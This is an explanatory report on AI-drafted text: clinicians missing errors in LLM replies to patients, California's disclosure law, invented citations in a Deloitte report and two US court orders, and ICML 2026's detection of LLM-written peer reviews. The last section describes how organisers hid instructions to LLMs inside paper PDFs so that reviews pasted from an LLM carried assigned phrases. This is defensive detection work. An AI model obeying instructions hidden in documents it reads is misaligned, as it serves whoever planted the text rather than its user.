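*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an LLM's draft a clinician would have to change. The Dartmouth College researchers started with 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large academic hospital. They kept most of these for training LLMs and used the rest to compare LLM drafts with the replies clinicians had written to the same messages. Another LLM checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft.

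The comparison gives two numbers. Precision is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply and could stay. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. A long, rambling draft can have high recall and low precision, so the researchers combined the two in a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

One test used 300 real patient messages, with replies from clinicians paid to answer without the usual time pressure. Three LLMs small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers averaged a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.26. A clinician would therefore have deleted about 93% of the draft and still had to add about three-quarters of what she wanted to say. The average F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.10.

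The drafts did much better when scored only on whether they covered the same themes as the clinician's reply, such as a medical plan or reassurance. F1 then rose to 0.58. The LLMs were particularly weak at asking patients for more information. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet, but her physician deleted that and asked whether she might be pregnant.

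A draft that differs from a doctor's reply is not necessarily wrong, since two good doctors would also answer differently. The scores above come from small models, and the best current LLMs would probably do better. Seegmiller and colleagues report that training the models on what clinicians consider a good reply improved performance by 33%, but in the test with 300 messages that meant F1 rose only from 0.10 to 0.14. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially once physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content.

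### What patients thought of the drafts

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of volunteers who advise Duke University's health system in North Carolina, nearly all current or former patients. Of the 2,511 people invited in late 2023, 1,455 responded. Their median age was 57, and most of those whose education was on record had a degree.

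Over three weeks, each participant received three imaginary exchanges, about a routine prescription refill, a drug's side effect and a scan that showed a possible cancer. For each topic, physicians wrote one reply and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already dated by the end of 2023, wrote another. The researchers labelled each reply as human, as AI or not at all. This gave 18 combinations of topic, author and label, and the label was false in six of them.

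Participants rated their satisfaction, the usefulness of the information and how cared for they felt, each on a five-point scale. GPT-3.5's replies scored 0.30 points higher than the physicians' for satisfaction, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for feeling cared for. Its replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which probably raised their scores. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. Unlabelled replies did about as well as those with a human label, which fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that readers of an email assume a human wrote it.

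| Replies | Participants who were satisfied |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 85.0% |
| Written by physicians | 75.6% |
| Labelled "human" | 82.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |
| Labelled "AI" | 78.0% |

As in Festor and colleagues' experiment, the label's effect did not clearly depend on who had written the reply. A truthfully labelled AI reply would therefore score about 0.17 points higher than a truthfully labelled physician's reply (the AI text's 0.30 advantage minus the 0.13 disclosure penalty). Contrary to their expectation, Cavalier and colleagues did not find that patients objected to AI more when the subject was serious, but they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to show this.

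Two of the physicians had checked GPT-3.5's replies for accuracy and made minimal changes, so nobody in the survey read dangerous advice. The survey measured satisfaction, a form of trust, and gave participants no wrong answer to accept or reject. This limits its support for the researchers' suggestion that patients do not show automation bias, which they based on participants preferring messages they thought came from a clinician. The survey also can't show how a patient would feel if an AI wrote the message about her own scan.

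### Errors that physicians missed

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch mistakes in AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the method. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft that they could edit before sending. Four of the 18 drafts contained an error.

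Medical Economics describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. On average, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors.

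Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic therefore can't treat an edit as proof that somebody checked the medical content, because a physician may shorten a greeting or soften a phrase without asking whether the child has diabetes.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload and 75% thought them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the error-free drafts made the physicians less vigilant, since people check a machine less carefully when it is usually right. If so, doctors might check even less carefully in a hospital where fewer than four in 18 drafts contain errors.

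There are also reasons to expect fewer misses in practice. A doctor who knows a child's history may be quicker to suspect diabetes, and she has more reason to be careful with a real patient than with a fictional one. Clinicians also seem less willing to send a draft untouched in real practice. At one hospital in Hu and colleagues' review, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. All 20 physicians in the simulation worked from drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing for themselves.

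### How many errors might reach patients

The usage figures and the simulation allow a rough estimate:

errors reaching patients = drafts × share with a serious error × share of those used × share of errors missed.

Suppose an LLM drafts replies to 1,000 patient messages that clinicians then answer, and 5% of the drafts, or 50, contain a serious error. For comparison, Hu and colleagues cite a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. Cancer is a riskier subject than most, and newer LLMs probably make fewer such errors.

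Suppose too that clinicians use 19.4% of the drafts, as in New York, and use faulty drafts as often as good ones. They then use 9.7 of the 50 faulty drafts. If they miss 70% of the errors, roughly as in the simulation, 6.8 serious errors reach patients, about one for every 29 replies that began as an AI draft.

The assumption that clinicians use bad drafts as often as good ones is probably too pessimistic. The table shows how the estimate changes with this and other assumptions.

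| Assumption changed | Serious errors reaching patients per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| Clinicians use bad drafts half as often | 3.4 |
| Clinicians use bad drafts a quarter as often | 1.7 |
| Clinicians use 35.8% of all drafts, good and bad | 12.5 |
| Only 1% of drafts contain a serious error | 1.4 |
| Only 1% contain an error, but clinicians use 80% of drafts and miss 90% of errors | 7.2 |

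The estimates of 3.4 and 1.7 apply only if clinicians reject drafts with errors for some other reason, such as length or a clumsy tone. If they reject a draft because they spotted the error, the 70% miss rate already accounts for that, and lowering the rate of use as well would count it twice.

The last line of the table shows what could happen as LLMs improve. Clinicians currently reject most drafts, which keeps many errors from reaching patients. If drafts became five times as reliable, clinicians would have good reason to use more of them and might check each one less. Patients could then receive about as many serious errors as before, spread over four times as many AI-drafted replies. Doctors also make mistakes when they write without AI, so none of these figures is a count of errors added by AI.

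### Whether to tell the patient

University of California San Diego Health tells patients when a clinician has used an AI draft. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* quotes its notice: "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the physician's name.

Some members of the committee that oversees AI there doubted that a notice was necessary. Clinicians already use other shortcuts to write their notes, and mentioning AI might worry patients. The committee decided in favour of disclosure partly because patients may notice that a reply does not sound like their doctor. If nobody has told them why, they may question whether the doctor's messages are authentic.

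In the Duke survey, patients were slightly less satisfied when a label disclosed AI's involvement, which gives hospitals a reason not to disclose it. Cavalier and colleagues also cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full explanation of the technology and its risks could overwhelm people who trust their clinicians to decide well. But Cavalier and colleagues argue that satisfaction should not determine whether hospitals disclose AI use, because patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including its source. Patients also have less power than their clinicians, which they see as a reason not to hide things from them. A hospital could ask each patient whether she wants to know, though the researchers think this would be hard to manage.

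Telling patients appears to do little harm, since 78% of the Duke participants were satisfied even with the AI label. The case for not telling them would be stronger if clinicians checked drafts thoroughly, because the advice would then be the doctor's in every way that matters to the patient. However, the simulation gives little reason to assume that clinicians check this thoroughly.

The wording of a notice can also mislead. San Diego's notice says that the physician "reviewed and edited" the message, which would be untrue if she sent the draft unchanged. It also says "generated automatically" without mentioning AI, so a patient might picture the kind of automation that sends appointment reminders. When Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 participants to rank five possible notices, the most popular, ranked first by a third of them, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support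 of automated tools". If Dr. T. merely approved the draft, this notice wrongly presents the doctor as the writer and the software as the helper. It also resembles the label "human with AI assistance", under which readers in Nahar and colleagues' study missed the most fallacies.

### California's AB 3030 and its exemption

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires a hospital, clinic or doctor's office to tell patients when it uses generative AI to communicate with them about their health. The notice must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of an audio message. The message must also explain how to reach a human. The law does not require this for administrative matters such as appointments and bills. The state's medical boards can act against physicians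 who break the law.

The law also contains a human-review exemption. A message needs neither the notice nor the contact instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it. The European Union has a comparable exemption for certain published texts. California's exemption covers the whole workflow described above, provided the person who checks the draft is licensed or certified. The doctor in the ibuprofen example could therefore send his message in California without mentioning AI.

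The bill did not originally have this exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's April analysis, *AB 3030* (2024), said that patients should know about AI so that they could apply "an appropriate degree of skepticism". The committee's version required even a reviewed message to carry a notice that AI had generated it and a human had reviewed it. In the Medical Board of California's May *Legislative Analysis* (2024), staff recommended supporting a bill with that requirement. An amendment in June added the exemption, according to the board's August *Legislative Analysis* (2024).

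If the physicians in the simulation read the drafts they sent, every draft would have qualified for the exemption. Twenty physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts, and in about 53 of those 80 reviews the error stayed in the message. In California, no patient who received one of those messages would have had a right to a notice. The parent of the child with ketoacidosis would have read that the child probably had a stomach virus, in a message under the name of a doctor who had, in the law's terms, read and reviewed it.

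The law does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time, requires no record of the review and does not require the reviewer to compare the draft with the patient's chart. A physician who spends ten seconds on a draft can claim the exemption.

The exemption does have advantages. It gives clinics a reason to have a qualified person read every message, because unread messages need a notice. Patients might also stop noticing the notices if every AI-assisted reply had one. A notice might not have saved the child, since experiments have found little evidence that an AI label makes people read more carefully.

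Still, the committee wanted patients to be sceptical of advice written by AI, and scepticism is most useful when the clinician has missed an error. Neither the clinician nor the patient knows which messages contain missed errors. The committee's earlier wording would have told patients both that AI had drafted the message and that a clinician had reviewed it. Judging by the Duke survey, that wording would probably have reduced patient satisfaction only slightly.

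California returned to the subject in 2026 with a new bill, AB 1979. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Mia Bonta, who warned that a human in the loop "is not a panacea". She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased AI model. The governor signed the bill on 30 September.

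The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires clinics to take reasonable steps so that clinicians keep "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. It exempts communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders, but would probably cover a draft that suggests a diagnosis. The rule protects clinicians' freedom to disagree with the AI, but the physicians in the simulation already had that freedom and still missed most of the errors. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) describes the duty under AB 3030 as existing law, and the new act keeps the exemption for reviewed messages.

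Another bill that year, AB 2575, would have required clinics to give notice that a health worker can override AI-generated communications. It would also have barred companies that develop or deploy the AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the clinician should have overridden it. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) lists the bill as vetoed.

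## A consultancy report and two court orders with undisclosed AI text

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte in Australia and two federal judges in the United States put their names to documents containing AI text that readers had no reason to attribute to AI. Unlike a doctor who approves an AI draft, at least one of the judges did not know that software had written any of the text.

### Deloitte's review of a welfare compliance system

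In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review independently whether its Targeted Compliance Framework worked as intended. The framework is a partly automated system that can stop people's unemployment payments when they miss appointments or other obligations. The department published the final report in July 2025.

An academic who studies welfare noticed that some of the references were wrong, and on 22 August a journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about them. The department later released the journalist's list, along with other correspondence, under freedom-of-information law. Deloitte had attributed two 2021 books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one of them on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book exists, though she has written blog posts with similar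 titles. A 2012 article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either. Deloitte also cited a real article by Terry Carney, but gave it the wrong title and used it to support a point about modular software design. According to the journalist, Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained an invented quotation from Amato, a Federal Court case about an automated welfare debt.

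Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary of the department, left Deloitte a phone message that afternoon, then emailed to ask for an answer by the end of the day. Deloitte's staff apologised. On 2 September the firm wrote to the Department of Finance, which manages the government's consultancy arrangements, and acknowledged that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors. On 26 September it sent corrected documents to the employment department, which published them in early October. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a "tool chain" (a set of connected programs) built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

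In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), dated 14 October, chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". She did not mention AI. Deloitte also agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, about 22% of the total.

### Who knew about the AI, and when

Deloitte used generative AI for two purposes, and the department and the public learned of them at different times.

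| What the AI did | When the department knew | Where the public could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to analyse the welfare system's computer code | It had agreed to this use | The October version of the report |
| Completed and formatted citations, and summarised a court case | By 8 September 2025 | The released correspondence |

Deloitte linked the errors to the second use. In its letter to the Department of Finance, the firm wrote that the employment department "was advised of the nature and cause of the errors". Rishniw disputed this on 8 September, writing that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations and references but had never told her department that generative AI was the cause. She asked the firm to correct its statement to Finance in writing.

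"Poorly transcribed" suggests a person copying carelessly. If Rishniw's account is right, officials took an AI system's errors for human ones until they learned what Deloitte had told Finance. The correspondence mostly supports her. She referred to Deloitte's acknowledgement that its staff had not followed the firm's policy on telling clients about AI, and Deloitte did not contest her account when it replied on 26 September. But some of the exchanges were by phone and at a meeting, so the letters are not a complete record of what Deloitte's staff told officials.

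Deloitte's reply also described what it had added about AI to the report, which covered the agreed analysis of computer code. The firm listed the changes to the citations and the court summary as corrections, without mentioning the AI that had probably caused the errors. A reader of the October version could easily conclude that the invented books had come from the tool for analysing code.

### Whether the findings were unaffected

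Deloitte told the department that its corrections "do not impact, affect or change the findings and recommendations". This is plausible for part of the report, because whether software applies the welfare rules correctly depends on code, tests and records rather than on an invented law book.

The claim is harder to accept for the report's discussion of what the law requires. The Amato error was in the body of the report, in a summary of what happened in court. If the journalist described Carney's article correctly, Deloitte's point about software design would still lack support even with the article's title corrected.

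How the false references arose also matters. If a consultant based a sentence on a real article and an LLM garbled the title while formatting the footnote, the consultant could correct the title and leave the sentence alone. Carney's article might fit this explanation, since Deloitte had the author, journal, year and issue right. Crawford's blog posts might also have turned into books this way, but Deloitte cited pages 47 to 49 of one book and 112 to 115 of the other, and blog posts don't usually have page numbers. Nobody in the correspondence identified a real work that the LLM could have garbled into the Adams article. Rishniw described the task as "completing and formatting citations", so a consultant could also have written a claim first and had the LLM supply a source for it.

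To check Deloitte's claim, a reader would need a copy of the report with every change marked. She would need to know which sentence each false reference had supported and what supports that sentence now. If Deloitte replaced one invented book with several real ones, its consultants probably did not take the sentence from any particular source. She would also need the evidence behind each recommendation, such as test results, and a record of the consultants' prompts and the AI's responses.

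Deloitte emailed the marked copies to the department two minutes after its letter, with a subject line that began "Not for distribution". The firm called its check an independent review, but its own chief risk officer directed it, and the letter gave the conclusion without explaining how the reviewers had tested the findings. Deloitte may be right that the findings stand, but an outsider has little way to confirm that from the letter.

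### An intern's research and a clerk's draft

Federal judges in the United States sign opinions that their staff help to write. Law clerks, who are often recent graduates, research the law and prepare drafts, and student interns sometimes do too. The judge receives their advice before signing the ruling.

The first of the two cases came from the chambers of Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey, where investors were suing a drug company called CorMedix. On 30 June 2025 the court issued an opinion refusing to dismiss the suit. Senator Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, described what happened next in a letter asking Neals for an explanation. On 22 July the company's lawyers told the judge that his opinion contained false quotations. It quoted a statement that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but those words were not in the cited source. Other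 quotations did not appear in the court decisions cited for them. The opinion also misreported some earlier lawsuits as having been allowed to continue when judges had dismissed them. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July.

Neals (2025) explained in a letter of 20 October that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. The intern's law school and the chambers both prohibited this, although Neals had only given his staff the rule orally. Every draft was supposed to pass through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, before it reached the docket, the court's record of a case. This one, an early draft, went onto the docket before that review through what Neals called "human error".

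On 19 August Neals issued a new opinion, which again refused to dismiss the suit. Grassley complained that it did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals answered by quoting a footnote acknowledging that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". Grassley was wrong on that point, but the footnote did not mention AI or the false quotations, so someone who read only the footnote would think that the court had filed the wrong version of a document.

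In the second case, on 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the errors that the state's lawyers reported. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted state law, made factual statements that the record did not support and referred to four people who did not appear in the case. On 23 July Wingate replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date, and removed the first version from public view. He then declined to explain the errors, which he called "clerical".

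Wingate (2025) explained what had happened in October, after Grassley had written to him too. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and answer service, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. As in New Jersey, an early draft went onto the docket without the usual levels of review. Wingate wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, rather than errors in the core legal reasoning. That distinction is hard to maintain, because the order blocked one state law and misquoted state law in doing so.

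Neither judge said who had put the draft on the docket or whether he had read it first, although Grassley had asked Neals to describe his part in the review. Neals wrote that the intern had hidden the use of ChatGPT, while Wingate did not say whether his clerk had told him about Perplexity.

In FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*, a Perplexity spokesperson said the service had been "1.84% inaccurate" that day and advised users to check its work. The spokesperson did not explain what the percentage measured. If it meant that 1.84% of individual statements were wrong, and errors occurred independently, the chance of at least one error in a draft with 50 statements would be

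1 − (1 − 0.0184)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

A tool that gets nearly every statement right can therefore still produce a faulty order more than half the time, unless somebody checks the draft.

### How the three chains compare

| | Deloitte report | CorMedix opinion | Mississippi order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI | Deloitte staff | An intern | A law clerk |
| Signatory | Deloitte | Judge Neals | Judge Wingate |
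| Who reported the errors | A welfare academic, through a journalist | The company's lawyers | The state's lawyers |
| Time from the document's date to the report of errors | 49 days | 22 days | At most 3 days |
| Known cost | A$97,587.11 | A new opinion, 50 days after the first | A replacement order |
| Rule that followed | AI terms in government consultancy contracts | A written ban on AI in legal research and drafting | Review by a second clerk, and printed copies of cited cases |

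The lawyers in the court cases had the knowledge and the motive to find the errors. CorMedix's lawyers could look up what their client had said, and Mississippi's lawyers knew who their opponents were. The employment department was in a weaker position because it had hired Deloitte for outside expertise. It accepted the report, and someone outside the chain found the false references.

The judges' new rules only partly address what went wrong in their cases. Neals put in writing a ban that an intern had broken when it was oral. A written ban is harder to misunderstand, but an intern who breaks it still has good reason to keep quiet. The printed cases that Wingate now requires would expose an invented precedent, but the errors that the state's lawyers reported concerned parties, facts and a statute. The second clerk is more likely to catch those, provided she compares the draft with the case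 record.

Neals's and Wingate's chambers both had citation-checking software that contained AI, and both judges wrote that clerks verify its results. One AI system can therefore be used to draft an order and another to review it, with a clerk responsible for checking both.

### Why these texts came to light

Readers noticed these texts because they contained false details that someone could look up. A person who searches for Crawford's book and finds nothing can tell that something is wrong without having a view on welfare policy. If the LLM had instead cited her real 2017 book on the Australian constitution, with a plausible page number, for a point she never made, only someone who opened the book would have noticed. Even a careful reader might have taken a weak recommendation from the LLM for Deloitte's professional judgement if its references had been sound.

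The errors did not prove that AI was involved, because people also misquote and make copying mistakes. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* mentions that CorMedix's lawyers did not raise the possibility of AI in their letter to Neals. They listed the errors, and the chambers later confirmed the cause.

Other consultancy reports have contained false references. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Deloitte report for a Canadian province on its shortage of nurses and doctors, which cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. In August 2026, *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reported that the firm had also helped write the government's response to an investigation by Brake's news outlet. Anyone who thought the government had written that response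 itself was also mistaken about its source, even if no AI was involved. In October 2026, Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte over an AI-aided report on universities. That report contained wrong sums as well as fake references, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). A wrong sum can affect a finding directly, and a reader who checks only the footnotes will miss it.

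AI use in American courts is far more common than withdrawn orders. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges, and 112 answered. About 60% of them had used AI in their judicial work. The margin of sampling error is about nine percentage points, and judges with an interest in AI may have been more willing to reply. AI use also includes much more than drafting rulings, and most of it may be harmless. But two withdrawn orders cannot show how often AI text enters rulings, because the parties would have had no similar reason to complain about an AI-written argument with accurate quotations. Better LLMs make such arguments more likely, since they invent fewer references.

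### What Australian consultants must disclose

The federal government published model contract clauses on AI on 17 March 2025, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025). Deloitte had started its review three months earlier. One clause requires a supplier to get the agency's written approval before using AI to provide a service. *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons, explains that this would cover even a consultant's background research. But the Digital Transformation Agency, which developed the clauses, offers them only as guidance, so an agency can leave them out.

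The government then decided to go further for consultants on its panels, which are lists of suppliers it has already assessed. According to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, those suppliers must declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. Consultants remain fully responsible for what they deliver, whether or not they use AI.

The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) puts the requirement into practice. Most federal departments must use this panel for management consultancy. When a department asks for a quote, it states whether the supplier may use AI. If AI is allowed, the supplier must describe how it proposes to use it. The guide also advises departments that excluding AI could make the work slower and more expensive. In an email about the new contract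 terms, the Department of Finance said that suppliers may use only AI systems the client has approved, must check the quality of the output and must keep detailed records of their AI use.

Consultancies on this panel must therefore now disclose their use of AI to the department. Under these terms, the employment department would have had clear grounds to object to AI-completed citations it had not approved. It would also have been entitled to expect records of what the AI had done, which might have helped to test Deloitte's claim about its findings.

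Mallesons advises agencies to decide whether a supplier needs consent for each use of AI or can have one system approved for several uses. If a department approved GPT-4o without specifying the uses, a consultant could argue that the approval covered footnotes as well as computer code. The consulting firm also has to know how its own staff are using AI. Deloitte already had a policy on telling clients about AI, but its staff did not follow it.

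The terms Finance describes do not require anyone to tell the public about AI use. A department could receive a full account of a consultant's AI use and publish the report without mentioning it, much as the employment department did in July 2025 with the AI it had approved. Finance has stricter rules for its own employees. According to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*, they must disclose AI use when a reader could reasonably mistake the content for human work, when it significantly influences a decision, or when no expert in the subject has reviewed it. Deloitte's citations would have met the first condition, but the guidance does not cover outside consultants.

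According to ANU Cybernetics' *Digital Transformation Agency*, federal agencies must also publish transparency statements about AI and name the officials accountable for it. These statements cover an agency's general arrangements, so a reader would not learn from them whether an LLM had helped to write a particular consultant's report.

### What US judges and their staff must disclose

The federal courts circulated interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders. The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) summarised it for Grassley. In the guidance, the courts caution judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases. They recommend that users independently verify everything AI produces, and remind them that they are accountable for work done with its help. On disclosure, they recommend only that users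 consider whether to disclose their use of AI and to whom.

This guidance does not require interns to tell the judge or the parties that they used AI, or judges to tell the public. An individual judge can still require staff to disclose it. Lawyers who file invented citations, by contrast, risk sanctions from the same courts.

Local practice varies widely. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, one of Jaitley's co-authors, says that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* describes courts ranging from those that supply their own tools and training to those with unwritten policies that amount to "don't ask, don't tell". Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports that, in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, about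 a third of judges allow AI in their chambers and nearly a quarter have no official policy. A clerk in a chambers without a policy may not know whether the judge would want to be told about AI use.

Under a ban like Neals's, a judge needs no form for interns to declare AI use, but he also gets no warning when one of them breaks the rule. If chambers allowed AI and required staff to label the passages it produced, the judge and clerks would know which quotations to check first. The labels would have to stay in the draft, because a second clerk or the judge may read it long after the person who used the AI has moved on to another case.

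The federal courts may adopt firmer rules. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report from September, says that the courts' AI task force has made 30 recommendations and could issue more guidance within a year. The interim guidance was one of the 30. The courts have never published it, so litigants can learn what it recommends about disclosure only from the summary that the courts sent to Grassley.

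## Hidden instructions that exposed AI-written peer reviews

Readers noticed the AI text in the Deloitte report and the two court orders because it contained false details. In 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) detected LLM-written reviews without relying on such mistakes. They hid instructions to LLMs in the papers they sent out for review, and hundreds of reviews came back containing the phrases specified in the instructions.

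### The chain from reviewer to decision

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which choose papers by asking other researchers for advice. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had 24,661 submitted papers and 17,886 reviewers. A reviewer describes a paper's strengths and weaknesses and scores it from 1 to 6. An area chair reads the reviews, leads a discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare borderline cases, and the four programme chairs make the final decisions. They accepted 26.6% of the papers.

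Authors receive reviews without the reviewers' names. Unlike a patient, who can judge a message by what she knows of her doctor, they have only the text and the conference's assurance that a qualified person wrote it.

The area chair also needs to know whether the reviews are independent. Papers in ICML's main track received an average of 3.8 reviews each. If two reviewers paste in answers from the same LLM, the area chair may mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

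### A choice of two policies

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. Before the next conference, the organisers surveyed past reviewers. Of the 74 people who answered one survey, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a complete ban, and about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed LLMs (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*).

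The organisers therefore adopted two policies. The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish text they had written themselves. They could not ask it for strengths and weaknesses, points to raise or a draft review. The advice was still supposed to come from the reviewer, even if an LLM improved the wording.

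Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 7,041 main-track papers (29.4%), but they then had to accept the same policy when they reviewed other papers. Of the reviewers the organisers asked, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one and 49.9% would accept either. The organisers did not impose the ban on anyone who had asked for the permissive policy, though 486 reviewers whom area chairs recruited later had to follow it. Reviewers wrote about 53,000 reviews under the ban and 34,000 under the permissive policy.

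ICML showed each reviewer's policy only to that reviewer, not to the area chair or the authors. But authors who had insisted on the ban knew that it applied to all their reviewers, so for them the policy worked like a source label reading "human". ICML's instructions also required reviewers to confirm on the review form that they had followed their policy.

### Two phrases from a list of 170,000

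*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked for LLM-written reviews. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They then added text to the paper's PDF that a person would not normally see but an LLM would read, instructing the LLM to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer had an LLM review the PDF and pasted its answer into the form, the submitted review usually contained both phrases.

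Computer scientists call this technique indirect prompt injection because the LLM receives the instruction from a document rather than from its user. Unlike a watermark that an AI system adds to its own text, the technique did not require the conference to get help from the companies that run the LLMs.

The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 = 14,449,915,000,

or about 14.45 billion. Suppose that a reviewer who has never used an LLM happens to write two phrases from the list. The chance that they are the two assigned to that paper is one in 14.45 billion.

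### How the method limits false accusations

A low error rate per review is not enough for a conference that checks tens of thousands of reviews. A test that wrongly flags one human-written review in a thousand would make about 53 false accusations in 53,000 such reviews. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method that ICML adapted, therefore limit the chance of even one false flag in the whole collection, known as the family-wise error rate.

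Rao and colleagues rejected the more obvious approach of looking for wording typical of LLMs, because a person who naturally writes that way would come under suspicion at every conference. People's writing also changes, partly because they read so much LLM text, so old reviews are a poor guide to what a human might write now.

A random draw avoids both problems. Suppose the organisers assign each review one phrase from a list, and a person writes the review without knowing which. If the review happens to contain three phrases from a list of 100,000, the chance that one of them is the assigned phrase is three in 100,000, whatever the person's style. Adding up these chances for all the reviews gives an upper limit:

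chance of at least one false flag ≤ phrases from the list found in all human reviews ÷ phrases on the list.

One list in the paper consisted of 109,989 invented citations, each a surname and a year. Rao and colleagues searched for them in 10,022 real reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The reviews contained an average of 0.032 of these citations each, or about 320 in total. Dividing 320 by 109,989 gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the chance of falsely accusing even one reviewer.

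A short list of common terms works much less well. Another list had 1,000 technical terms, and the average review contained 4.6 of them. By the same reasoning, flagging every review that contained its assigned term should have produced about 46 false accusations. When the researchers tested reviews individually with a loose threshold, they got about 48.

When the limit is too high, the software can set aside the reviews and phrases with the most matches, though it then misses more LLM reviews. It must do this before it looks up which phrase belongs to which review, or the draw would no longer protect anyone. To test this, the researchers added 100 LLM-written reviews to the real ones from 2021. With the technical terms and a 5% limit on the chance of any false flag, the software made no false flags but caught only 4 of the 100. With the invented citations and a stricter limit of 1%, it caught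 all 100, again with no false flags. It did equally well with the citations on 28,028 reviews from 2024.

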